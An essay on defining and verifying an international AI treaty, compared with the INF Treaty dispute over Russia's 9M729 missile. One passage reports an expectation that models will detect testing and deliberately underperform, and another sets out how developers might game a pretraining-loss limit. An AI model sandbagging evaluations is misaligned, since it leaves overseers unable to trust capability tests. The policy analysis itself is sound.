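All of these numbers are uncertain, because companies often keep their training compute secret and few tests stay useful long enough to show a trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured how much the ability achieved with a fixed amount of compute rose each year, and got results from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its scale. But the same compute clearly produces more ability over time. Epoch AI points out that gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does much better on a broad test of knowledge.

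A ban might also slow the rate at which a fixed compute limit becomes outdated. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes that help more in larger training runs: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If efficiency gains depend on scale, a treaty that stopped training runs from growing would also prevent some future gains. Epoch AI calculates that the paper's results imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls only 2.23-fold a year at 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, a training run at a fixed limit could achieve after two years what would take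 five times as much compute today.

That would help a treaty, but the evidence for it comes from experiments no larger than 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

The newest evidence comes from OpenAI's own pretraining loss figures, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any post-training, so lower is better. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, analyzed the figures two days later.

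*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) compares 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5 by their loss on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The loss, expressed as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

This doesn't mean that a compute threshold now becomes outdated seven times as fast, because a developer can lower its model's loss by using more compute or by using compute more efficiently, and only greater efficiency makes a fixed threshold outdated. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would produce a sharp break without any sudden change in the speed of research.

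Broader measures of ability show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a later METR note. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output. The loss data are a reason to take the table's shorter halving times seriously, but they don't provide a new halving time.

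### Limiting the loss itself

Pachocki also proposed that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage at length. In it, Pachocki predicts "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7.

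The proposal is for an industry standard, but a limit based on loss is also attractive for a treaty. Better pretraining methods and data lower the loss, so a developer could not stay within the limit simply by becoming more efficient.

A limit based on loss per token would be harder to apply across companies. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to the limit than they are. Negotiators could probably fix this by measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts.

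Deliberate evasion is a more serious problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it assigns zero probability to a letter that occurs in ordinary text. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Developers could also keep discovering better methods while the limit held, then advance rapidly when it ended. Under a treaty, those methods would make breakout quicker. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit is worth having, preferably with outside auditors and restrictions on research into better pretraining.

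The largest gap in a limit on pretraining loss is that it misses improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart with little difference in pretraining loss. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards a model for good answers. A limit on loss set at GPT-4's level would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025.

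### More computation at the time of use

Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer. The model can write out its reasoning before it answers, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and a program can recognize a correct solution, then 50 attempts give it about a 92% chance of finding one. This extra computation doesn't count toward a training limit because it involves no training. The draft treaty's definition of frontier methods also excludes techniques such as prompting, which don't change a model's parameters.

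Using more computation per answer may have a large effect on AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on several measures around the time developers began doing this. Developers also adopted heavier reinforcement learning in the same months, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

A training limit would still help somewhat here. Barnett (2026), of MIRI, points out in *The Closing Window* that if dangerous results need a great deal of computation, only large data centers could produce them, and inspectors would already be watching those. But a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few. If a small cluster were enough to do serious harm with a model, the treaty would have to control use as well as training, and inspectors would have to monitor much smaller groups of chips. Barnett concludes that preventing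 the training of such a model would be far easier than containing it.

### Why a capability threshold is hard to apply

The INF Treaty measured a cruise missile's range on a full tank. Tests of AI models have no equivalent limit, because a tester can nearly always allow more time, more attempts or better tools. One of the tests Epoch AI examined gave models five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and its results showed no acceleration in progress. If a treaty had used that test, its inspectors would have seen steady progress while other measures showed progress speeding up. Governments would have reason to argue for whichever conditions made their own models look weakest, much as Russia could choose how far to fly the RS-26.

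Tests also stop being useful once models can answer nearly every question, because they can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. In November 2026, METR said in the title of its capability update that the abilities relevant to AI research were "getting harder to measure", and Lorica wrote the next month that many benchmarks had become obsolete. Replacement tests have to anticipate what the next models will do. Pachocki admitted not knowing what the next abilities would be and said "we may not be testing for them today".

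Pachocki also expects models to get better at detecting when someone is testing them. The missile inspectors never had this problem, because tracking a missile by radar doesn't change how far it flies. A low score might mean that the model can't do the task, that the testers didn't try hard enough, or that the model detected the test and deliberately performed worse.

Even with a perfect test, a ban on a dangerous skill could also ban useful skills that come with it. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. One of them was 27 years old (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*). Finding such flaws can help attackers exploit them or defenders repair them. Finding and fixing a flaw both depend on understanding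 code, so a developer would struggle to train a model that was excellent at one and hopeless at the other. A ban on models that can find serious software flaws would therefore also ban some of the best tools for repairing them.

### Whether AI is the wrong kind of thing to ban

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, draw a much broader conclusion. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. AI, they argue, is a general-purpose capability, and countries compete over what goes into it, such as chips, factories, skilled people and electricity. Within a single day, the same model might help a lawyer with a brief, a criminal with phishing emails and a biologist with a protein, with "no inspectable change in inventory". (Dodge and Hochberg note that the AI model Claude largely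 wrote this part of their article, from ideas developed in conversation with one of them.)

The example is a good argument against bans on named uses, because an inspector could look at the same computers during all three jobs and see no difference. It is also a fair objection to capability thresholds, as Mythos Preview shows.

This argument applies less well to a compute threshold, which doesn't require anyone to tell a legal brief from a phishing campaign. Dodge and Hochberg say that GPU-hours (the time chips spend computing), model weights (or parameters) and engineering talent can't be inspected or capped. They are close to right about weights, which are easy to copy. But GPU-hours are a physical quantity that can in principle be inspected and capped, although inspectors can't yet measure their use precisely enough to catch a determined cheat.

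Dodge and Hochberg's alternative depends on some of the same measurements. They want the United States and its allies to deny chips, cloud access and chipmaking tools to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. This includes "the chips already in the wild", so someone would have to know where those chips are. Inspectors would have less to do than under a treaty, since the policy requires no access to Chinese data centers and no record of what American chips are doing. But Dodge and Hochberg concede that a lot gets past present controls, even hardware, which is the easiest part to see.

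They also expect China to break any treaty, so a better definition wouldn't change their minds.

### What it would cost to fix the definition

Negotiators could make the compute limit adjustable. Under the draft treaty, the head of the new agency could change the compute thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. The council would first seek consensus. If it had not reached one within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting would decide.

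Letting a council tighten the limit keeps it from becoming outdated, but gives governments less control over their own obligations than they expect. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could have changed the range limits in the INF Treaty without the other's consent. The draft gives the United States and China one vote each on a council of 15, with a quorum of ten. If only ten members attended and all of them voted, six could tighten the limit for the whole world. Giving both countries a veto would make the treaty easier to sign, but either could then block a reduction that it found inconvenient.

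The council would also have to guess how fast to lower the limit. Under Epoch AI's range, the limit after two years would need to be between 4 and 2,500 times lower. If the tenfold rate held for three years, 10^21 FLOP would achieve what 10^24 does now. A single H100 running at half its peak speed could do that much computation in a little over three weeks. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s outside its monitored facilities, so the agency would have to search for much smaller groups of chips. Barnett expects compute limits to become unworkable if one consumer graphics card is ever enough to train a dangerous model.

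Another remedy is to set the limit well below the level that anyone considers dangerous. A limit M times below the dangerous level stays safe for h × log2(M) months. A hundredfold margin would last about 14 months at the fastest rate in Epoch AI's range, two years at its best guess and more than six and a half years at the slowest rate. But nobody knows where the dangerous level is, so nobody can say how large the margin is. A large margin also forbids a lot of harmless work, and the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP is already below what it took to train some models now in use.

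The draft would let two-thirds of the council exempt larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving vehicles. These exemptions would allow some useful applications that the ban would otherwise block, but developers could also gain experience from the permitted runs that would help them with banned ones, just as Russia's lawful cruise missiles gave its engineers experience they could use on the 9M729.

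To make a margin last longer, the treaty would have to slow research. Barnett thinks governments would probably need such limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. The draft would restrict better training methods, training spread across many sites, new approaches to AI and more efficient chips. The limits would have to cover data as well as algorithms, because much of the progress comes from data. In small experiments covering 2019 to 2025, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found that better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The draft would also restrict methods of selecting and generating data, so it could apply to people whose job is cleaning up text.

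Enforcement would be intrusive. The agency could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and live, and place auditors inside some organizations. But Barnett warns that restrictions on researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

Governments could avoid most of these drawbacks with a narrow ban, for instance on using AI to develop biological weapons. It would not restrict ordinary developers, and far more countries might accept it. But models capable of the banned work would still exist, and a government could switch one to that work without building anything new. To verify compliance, inspectors would have to detect banned computing jobs among millions of lawful ones or confirm that chips were running only approved models. Either method would bring them closer to the secrets that governments and companies most want to protect.

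## How the accusation against Russia was handled

Even a ban with a clear definition needs a way to decide whether a country has broken it. Podvig and Woolf point out that the American and Russian arms treaties, unlike many agreements with more members, set up no independent body to collect data, judge disputes or enforce the rules. Each government had to judge for itself whether the other had broken the rules, then persuade the other to accept that judgment. The United States tried for six years to persuade Russia that the 9M729 missile was a violation, and failed. The two sides never agreed on which missile had flown in which test.

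### From the first tests to the public charge

According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials learned of the tests in 2008 and told Congress of their concerns in late 2011, Moscow in May 2013 and the NATO allies in January 2014. When the State Department published its finding in July 2014, President Barack Obama wrote to Vladimir Putin to propose talks. Officials from the two countries met that September. The Americans explained why they considered their own weapons legal, while the Russians denied any violation and complained that they had received no details.

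Five years passed between the first tests and the first U.S. complaint. Some Republicans believed that the Obama administration had kept quiet about the tests to protect New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the Senate had approved in 2010. Ford, who worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee before joining the White House staff in 2017, reports this suspicion but doesn't endorse it. People who worked on the analysis told him that it simply took a long time. Either way, Russia was well into its test program by the time the United States objected, and finished it by 2015.

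The United States then released its case in pieces:

| Date | What the United States disclosed | Russia's answer |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | A private complaint about a cruise missile | No violation |
| July 2014 | A public charge, without the missile's name or any evidence | No violation, and complaints about American weapons |
| 2017 | A list of what it had told Moscow, including the coordinates of tests, the companies involved and the name of the launcher's chassis | No such missile |
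| 29 November 2017 | The missile's name, 9M729 | The missile exists, but its range is legal |
| November 2018 | How Russia had tested the missile | The United States has still shown no evidence |

### Secrets on both sides

Podvig and Woolf think the United States had convincing evidence that the missile Russia flew long distances from a fixed launcher was the same one it later fired from a mobile launcher, but they say the United States never released that evidence to Russia or the public. American officials said they needed to protect their intelligence. Stefanovich answers that intelligence has sometimes been mistaken or political.

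The Americans had some reason for caution. Coats said Russia kept demanding information because it wanted to learn how the United States had detected the violation. But an innocent government would have asked for the evidence too, so the demands alone were a weak sign of guilt.

The United States' long delay in naming the missile is harder to explain. By early 2017 it had told Moscow where the tests took place and who built the missile, so the name can't have revealed much more. Podvig and Woolf think Russia could almost certainly identify the missile anyway, but that Washington made the issue harder to resolve by raising it in a "piecemeal and opaque" way. When Ford made the name public, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, admitted that the missile existed. An earlier disclosure might have ended the dispute over its existence years sooner.

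Russia was at least as secretive. The Dutch government told its parliament that Russia had completely denied the missile's existence to the United States until 2017 (letter published by the lower house, the Tweede Kamer, 2018). But Ryabkov later claimed that Russia had "never hidden" the missile (*Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov’s opening remarks at the briefing*, Russian Foreign Ministry, 2019).

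Russia also apparently insisted that a different missile had made the long flights. It could have supported this claim without any American secrets by identifying that missile and explaining its tests. Coats said that Russia refused to answer questions about those flights. *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* (Bugos, 2019) reported that the State Department was still complaining about the missing explanation after the treaty had ended.

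The Obama administration apparently required Russia to admit the violation first, even if only as an accident, and to promise to correct it, which made talks harder. The condition made some sense, because two governments can hardly agree on what to do about a missile that one of them says doesn't exist. But Russia would have had to admit the violation before seeing the evidence, and it claimed not to know what remedy the United States would accept.

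A right to examine a disputed missile could have given the two sides another way to begin resolving the dispute, but the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001 and had never covered cruise-missile factories.

### The commission's long silence

The treaty had a forum for such disputes, the Special Verification Commission, which could also agree on improvements to the treaty. But when the United States asked for a meeting in October 2016, the commission had not met since 2003, according to *U.S. to Press Russia on INF Dispute* (Reif, 2016).

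According to Stefanovich, Russia explains the gap by saying that the United States was not prepared to address its complaints about target missiles and drones. Russia had raised armed drones in the commission, the proper channel, in the early 2000s, but it could have called another meeting at any time. The Arms Control Association's *Next Steps on U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* noted in 2016 that neither side had sought to use the commission in the current dispute. The United States had instead spent three years pursuing its charge through diplomats and political leaders.

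The session took place in Geneva on 15 and 16 November 2016. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also sent delegations, because they had inherited Soviet sites that the treaty covered. The public record, the U.S. State Department's *Special Verification Commission (INF Treaty) Held 30th Session November 15-16 in Geneva* (2016), gives little more than the date and who attended. Russia apparently deployed the missile the following month.

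A second session ran from 12 to 14 December 2017. Four days before it began, the Trump administration announced military and economic measures against Russia over the missile. RFE/RL (2017), an American-funded broadcaster, reported that Ryabkov had warned that the American allegations could "derail" the session. The delegations agreed that the treaty was still important and that they would work to preserve it, but Russia continued to deny the violation.

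That was the commission's last meeting, according to Topychkanov and Davis in *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament*. The commission had held 29 sessions in the treaty's first 15 years and only two in the remaining 16. It might have been more useful in 2013, when Russia had not yet deployed the missile and the two governments were on better terms. By late 2016, the experts would have had to persuade Russia to give up a finished weapon.

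### Pressure from 2017

The measures announced in December 2017 were part of what Ford calls the "responsive strategy", which he had explained to Russia's ambassador, Anatoly Antonov, on 6 November. The Pentagon would begin research on banned missiles, within the limits of the treaty, and the Commerce Department would restrict exports to the two Russian design bureaus that made the 9M729 and its launcher. Congress authorized $58 million for responses to the Russian missile.

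In early 2018 the administration also announced plans for a nuclear cruise missile launched from submarines, and said it might reconsider them if Russia returned to compliance. This copied NATO's approach to the SS-20 in the 1980s. But besides giving up the 9M729, Russia would have had to reduce its shorter-range nuclear weapons and correct other "destabilizing behaviors".

Russia kept deploying the 9M729 missile and had several battalions of it by late 2018. *Russian and US policies on the INF Treaty endanger arms control*, from the Stockholm institute SIPRI, had argued that sanctions were unlikely to change Russia's military calculations and that new American weapons might make Russia feel more threatened.

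The outcome fits that prediction but is a weak test of Ford's approach. The pressure began after Russia had deployed the missile, and had lasted less than a year when President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, partly because of China. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty four years after the first American missiles arrived in Europe.

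### How the allies came to agree

The NATO allies took more than four years to endorse the American finding. *US–Russian nuclear arms control and disarmament*, by Topychkanov, Kile and Davis, traces how the allies' wording changed. In 2016 they only called on Russia to preserve the treaty. In July 2018 they said the most plausible assessment "would be" that Russia was in violation, and in October they changed "would be" to "is". NATO's *Statement on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), issued by the allies' foreign ministers on 4 December, said without qualification that the 9M729 missile violated the treaty.

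Ford attributes part of the delay to secrecy. The United States could show Britain all the relevant intelligence because both belong to the "Five Eyes" partnership, and Britain agreed first. France hinted that it might agree too if it could join the partnership, but the Americans declined. Ford thinks France and Germany also delayed because they did not want to admit that the treaty was failing and because they distrusted Trump.

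The allies' agreement is evidence for the charge, because most of them wanted to keep the treaty and had reason to look for flaws in the American case. The Netherlands said it had confirmed the violation independently. But according to Ford, the others also gave way because the United States was going to leave regardless. Their joint statement came six weeks after Trump's announcement, so a wish for unity may have influenced it as much as the intelligence did.

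Germany and other allies pressed Secretary of State Mike Pompeo to give diplomacy one last chance, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* (2018). In return for their support, they won a short delay, and Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance.

### The offer of January 2019

Russia made its most concrete offer during those 60 days, at talks in Geneva on 15 January 2019. It would display the 9M729 and demonstrate that the missile could not fly a banned distance. In exchange, the United States would demonstrate that its Mk 41 launchers in Romania could not be converted to fire banned cruise missiles. In Sputnik's *Russia Ready to Show US 'Unprecedented Transparency' Over SSC-8 Missile* (2019), Ryabkov said the treaty did not require such a display and called the offer "unprecedented transparency".

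The United States refused. Andrea Thompson, the under secretary of state for arms control, said an inspection would not allow the United States to "confirm the distance that missile can travel", according to the Congressional Research Service. She said Russia could return to compliance only by destroying the missiles in a way the United States could verify.

Thompson was right that seeing a missile on a stand proves little about its range, and Russia could have displayed an altered one. But experts who could measure its fuel tank and examine its engine could have estimated its range well. Nobody found out whether Russia would have allowed that much access. Russian officials were willing to keep talking, but Thompson said there were no plans for another meeting.

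Outside experts had suggested broader exchanges. SIPRI's researchers proposed that Americans visit the missile units at Elanskiy and Kapustin Yar while Russians visited the missile-defense sites in Romania and Poland. Others suggested altering the Mk 41 launcher so that it physically could not hold an offensive missile. These ideas would have let each side check the other without either having to admit a violation first.

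Russia rejected the demand to destroy the missiles. Ryabkov said that verifying their destruction would give American specialists a very deep look at Russia's missile programs, according to TASS's *US demands to dig deep into Russia’s missile sector inadmissible*. Destroying the missiles would also have looked like an admission of guilt.

The United States and most of its allies did not attend Russia's display near Moscow a week later. After both countries suspended the treaty, their top generals met in Vienna in March, Pompeo went to Sochi in May, and Thompson and Ryabkov met in Prague in June. None of these meetings made progress.

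### Three explanations of the failure

Ford blames Russia for cheating and lying, and the Obama administration for doing nothing but "wag its finger". Stefanovich blames the United States for ignoring Russian complaints and showing no evidence. He says that until early 2019 Russia sought technical solutions and wanted to adapt the treaty to new technology, without insisting that the United States eliminate its own disputed weapons. In February 2019, Russia's defense ministry responded to the American ultimatum by demanding for the first time that the United States destroy those weapons.

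Each account leaves out facts that support the other. Stefanovich does not mention that Russia denied the missile's existence for years, which is hard to reconcile with a search for technical solutions. Ford does not discuss the Mk 41 launchers. Russia's worry about them was reasonable, even if its legal argument was weak.

Podvig and Woolf cite a wider range of causes: the lack of agreed facts, the American handling of the charge, a treaty designed for the missiles of the 1980s, and two governments that no longer cared enough about the treaty to save it. Their explanation fits the record best, but it does not show which causes mattered most. Two earlier disputes, which the parties settled, help narrow down the causes.

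### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defenses against long-range missiles. It required each country to place its large early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outward, so that they could not guide interceptors for a nationwide defense. In the early 1980s the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building such a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. It had apparently chosen the site for convenience.

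The United States raised the matter in the treaty's commission in 1983. The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and accused the United States of building illegal radars in Greenland and Britain. Podvig and Woolf think this countercharge had some technical merit.

In 1987 the Soviet Union let three members of the US Congress visit the site. They largely agreed that the radar could not guide a missile defense, but they also saw that its location and direction broke the treaty. They doubted that it would be much use for tracking objects in space, a point Soviet representatives later conceded in the commission. Moscow offered to stop construction or change the radar's purpose, but Washington insisted that it be completely dismantled, and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in September 1989.

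The radar dispute also lasted six years and included denial, countercharges and an American demand for complete destruction, so none of these alone can explain why the 9M729 dispute was not resolved. The radar was easier to give up, though, because the violation had little military value, while the 9M729 was a working weapon that Russia was deploying.

### A red box on a missile

The other dispute concerned a much more useful weapon. START, the treaty on long-range weapons in force from 1994 to 2009, barred countries from adding warheads to an existing type of missile. A country could not avoid this rule by renaming a missile, because a new type had to be substantially different. By the 2000s Russia was retiring its old missiles with several warheads, and the only long-range missile it was building, the Topol-M, carried only one warhead. In 2007 Russia tested a Topol-M with several warheads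 and declared it a new type, the RS-24.

Podvig and Woolf say that this would normally have counted as a violation, and that it let Russia deploy hundreds more warheads than it otherwise could have. Yet the United States apparently decided not to challenge it. START's commission worked out a way for inspectors to tell the two missiles apart. Russia would mark the RS-24's launcher with paint or something similar, and attach a red-painted box to the front of the missile's container.

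The box solved the inspectors' problem but did not address the extra warheads. It worked because both governments knew what the RS-24 was and would rather accept a small fiction than argue about it. A similar fix would not have been enough for the 9M729, because the United States objected to Russia having the missile at all.

### What the settled disputes had in common

| | Krasnoyarsk radar | RS-24 missile | 9M729 missile |
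|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that both sides accepted | Where the radar was and which way it faced | That the missile was essentially a Topol-M | From late 2017, that the missile existed |
| Wider reason to settle | Progress on START and survival of the ABM Treaty | Keeping START running smoothly | Little that both governments wanted |
| Outcome | The Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar | A red box and a painted launcher | The treaty ended |

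The two sides could agree on the facts more easily in the disputes that were settled. A satellite could photograph a radar, and the visitors could see which way it faced. START inspectors were still working in 2007. But the 9M729 missile was illegal because of its range, which nobody could see, and the United States kept its best evidence secret.

The Soviet Union refused for six years to admit that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation. The radar's location was never in doubt, so the facts alone were not enough to settle the dispute. The Soviet Union gave way when the United States made clear that the Senate would probably not approve START while the radar stood. Gorbachev wanted START, so he had a reason to admit the violation.

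The United States had no such leverage over Russia after 2013. Some of Obama's officials realized that no new arms agreement could win enough support at home until Russia resolved the INF dispute, but Russia did not want to negotiate one with Obama. Trump's administration was more skeptical of arms control, and of the INF Treaty in particular.

Russia also had reason to doubt that a confession would save the treaty. Stefanovich says a main reason the Soviet Union gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar was to keep the United States in the ABM Treaty. The United States legally withdrew in 2002.

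## Settling accusations and withdrawals under an AI agreement

The United States and Russia argued about the 9M729 missile for 75 months, from the first American complaint in May 2013 to the end of the INF Treaty. The draft AI treaties are meant to settle such disputes in days. In the version by Scher and colleagues, an accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues modeled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, but they think even five may be too long.

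A deadline produces a quick answer, but the answer may be false. Russia could have met a five-day deadline in 2013 by denying that the missile existed. The next step therefore matters more than the deadline. An unsatisfied accuser could go to the new agency's executive council, which could ask for documents, hold closed technical sessions or order an inspection of a suspected site.

In Scher and colleagues' proposal, the council would start with two members, the United States and China, and would need consensus to order an inspection. Either country could block an inspection of its own territory, which would leave them in about the same position as the parties to the INF Treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* avoids this by letting a majority of a 15-member council order inspections and find a country in violation. A government that lost the vote could still refuse to admit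 inspectors, but everyone could see that it had refused, whereas few facts in the dispute over the 9M729 missile were that clear.

### Evidence that its holders would rather keep

The United States could track test flights of the 9M729 missile from outside Russia, but a banned training run, seen from outside the data center, may look like any other heavy use of chips. An accuser would therefore need evidence from companies, intelligence services or the operators who keep the records of chip use, all of whom have reasons to withhold it.

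Companies guard their methods closely even when they cooperate. Anthropic let METR see confidential material for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the important evidence it had to leave out. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one. A government with secret evidence could at least publish a similar description, so that others would know how much they were taking on trust.

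Intelligence services worry about exposing their sources. Scher and colleagues would have the agency receive tips in confidence but pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. Read literally, an American tip about a hidden Chinese data center could reach Beijing before any inspectors arrived. The annotated draft has no such clause.

Both drafts also rely on whistleblowers, whom the INF Treaty did not mention. Countries would have to protect people who report violations, treat their nondisclosure agreements as void and offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so a large secret project would probably need people other researchers know. But an accused government could call a whistleblower a spy or a liar, and other countries would then want documents or an inspection.

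Records of chip use could help an innocent country clear itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how a developer could send the full record of a training run to a data center that both sides trust, where technicians would rerun parts of the training. They could also compare the record with snapshots that individual chips had saved during training, a method the paper estimated was one to five years away. The accuser would not have to reveal how it became suspicious. However, a record of one training run can't rule out another run on undeclared chips.

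### When the two sides dispute a test

If the agreement used a capability threshold, the two sides could also argue about what a model can do. The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gave the same tasks to AI models. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a task takes a human expert. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model works.

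Test results can be very imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person. If a treaty had banned models with a horizon above 24 hours, the accused country could have cited the 12-hour estimate, and the accuser could have cited the upper bound of 66 hours.

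METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the best public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. This deals with the shortage of long tasks but doesn't settle which tasks should count. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

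Results from ordinary work can differ even more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. By comparison, Russia's stated range for the 9M729 and Fabian Hoffmann's estimate differ by a factor of about three and a half.

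Daley suggests preparing for such arguments before anyone makes an accusation. The two sides would agree on what kinds of cheating to test for, have independent teams repeat the tests, and publish the results with their uncertainty. A panel both sides trusted would handle the sensitive parts and keep its methods secret. This would make it harder to invent a new technical objection each time, but Daley admits it would fail if the governments did not trust the panel.

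### Years of argument and months of progress

Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The table applies that rate to the missile dispute and to the deadlines in treaties and proposals. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends one of these, a four-month notice period for leaving an AI agreement.

| Period | Length | Doublings | Growth in task length |
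|---|---|---|---|
| The 9M729 dispute, from first complaint to the treaty's end | 75 months | 20.8 | about 1.9 million times |
| Notice of withdrawal in both draft AI treaties | 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times |
| Notice of withdrawal from the INF Treaty | 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| Notice that Finke recommends | 4 months | 1.1 | 2.2 times |
| Time to answer an accusation under the drafts | 5 days | 0.05 | 1.03 times |

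The table illustrates pace and is not a forecast. After 20.8 doublings, a 27-hour horizon would become about 25,000 years of full-time work, and nobody could time people on such a task. The rate also comes from a period without a ban. A working ban would presumably slow progress, and a secret project would have fewer chips and people than today's industry. The table better fits a milder agreement that lets development continue, or the months after a ban has collapsed.

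Under a compute threshold, the speed of the chips matters more than METR's trend. The draft treaties give a country 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. In that time, a site with 100,000 H100s running at half their peak speed could perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what it took to train DeepSeek-R1. In the five days allowed for an explanation, it could perform more than 20 times the computation the draft allows in a single run.

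A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would need more than three weeks to reach the limit, so the same deadlines would leave inspectors some time to stop it. The procedure suits a small secret site better than a large registered one whose owner decides to break the rules. At the large sites, monitors would have to notice a banned run while it was under way. Daley points out that if they detect it only after someone has trained and copied the model, they learn about it too late to prevent it.

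### What would count as putting it right

The United States demanded that Russia destroy its 9M729 missiles in a way Americans could verify. Russia refused, but both sides knew how this could be done, because they had watched each other crush and burn missiles in 1988. A government that had trained a banned model could delete it in front of inspectors, but the inspectors could confirm only that one copy was gone, not whether others remained.

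Computer scientists have found the same limit in a smaller problem, removing particular data from a trained model. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) reports a method for doing this exactly, but cautions that deleting records from one store does not show that they are gone from backups, caches or saved versions of the model. The final parameters also cannot prove that the model never processed the data.

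The Soviet Union could have kept some missiles hidden too, and 72 SS-23s did turn up in Eastern Europe. But a hidden missile ages, needs a crew and a launcher, and can't be duplicated quickly. One surviving copy of a model is as good as the original, and even without a copy, the engineers would remember how they trained it.

This means a government that had broken the rules by accident could never fully clear itself, and a government that wanted to leave the agreement would always have a reason to say that the other had not complied. Negotiators could avoid some of this by deciding in advance what a violator must do, and choosing steps that inspectors can check. Under the drafts, the council could require a violator to accept more monitoring or give up AI hardware. Inspectors can count surrendered chips, and a model that needs a large cluster to run is of little use without one. Surrendering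 hardware would do much less to restrict a model that can run on a few chips.

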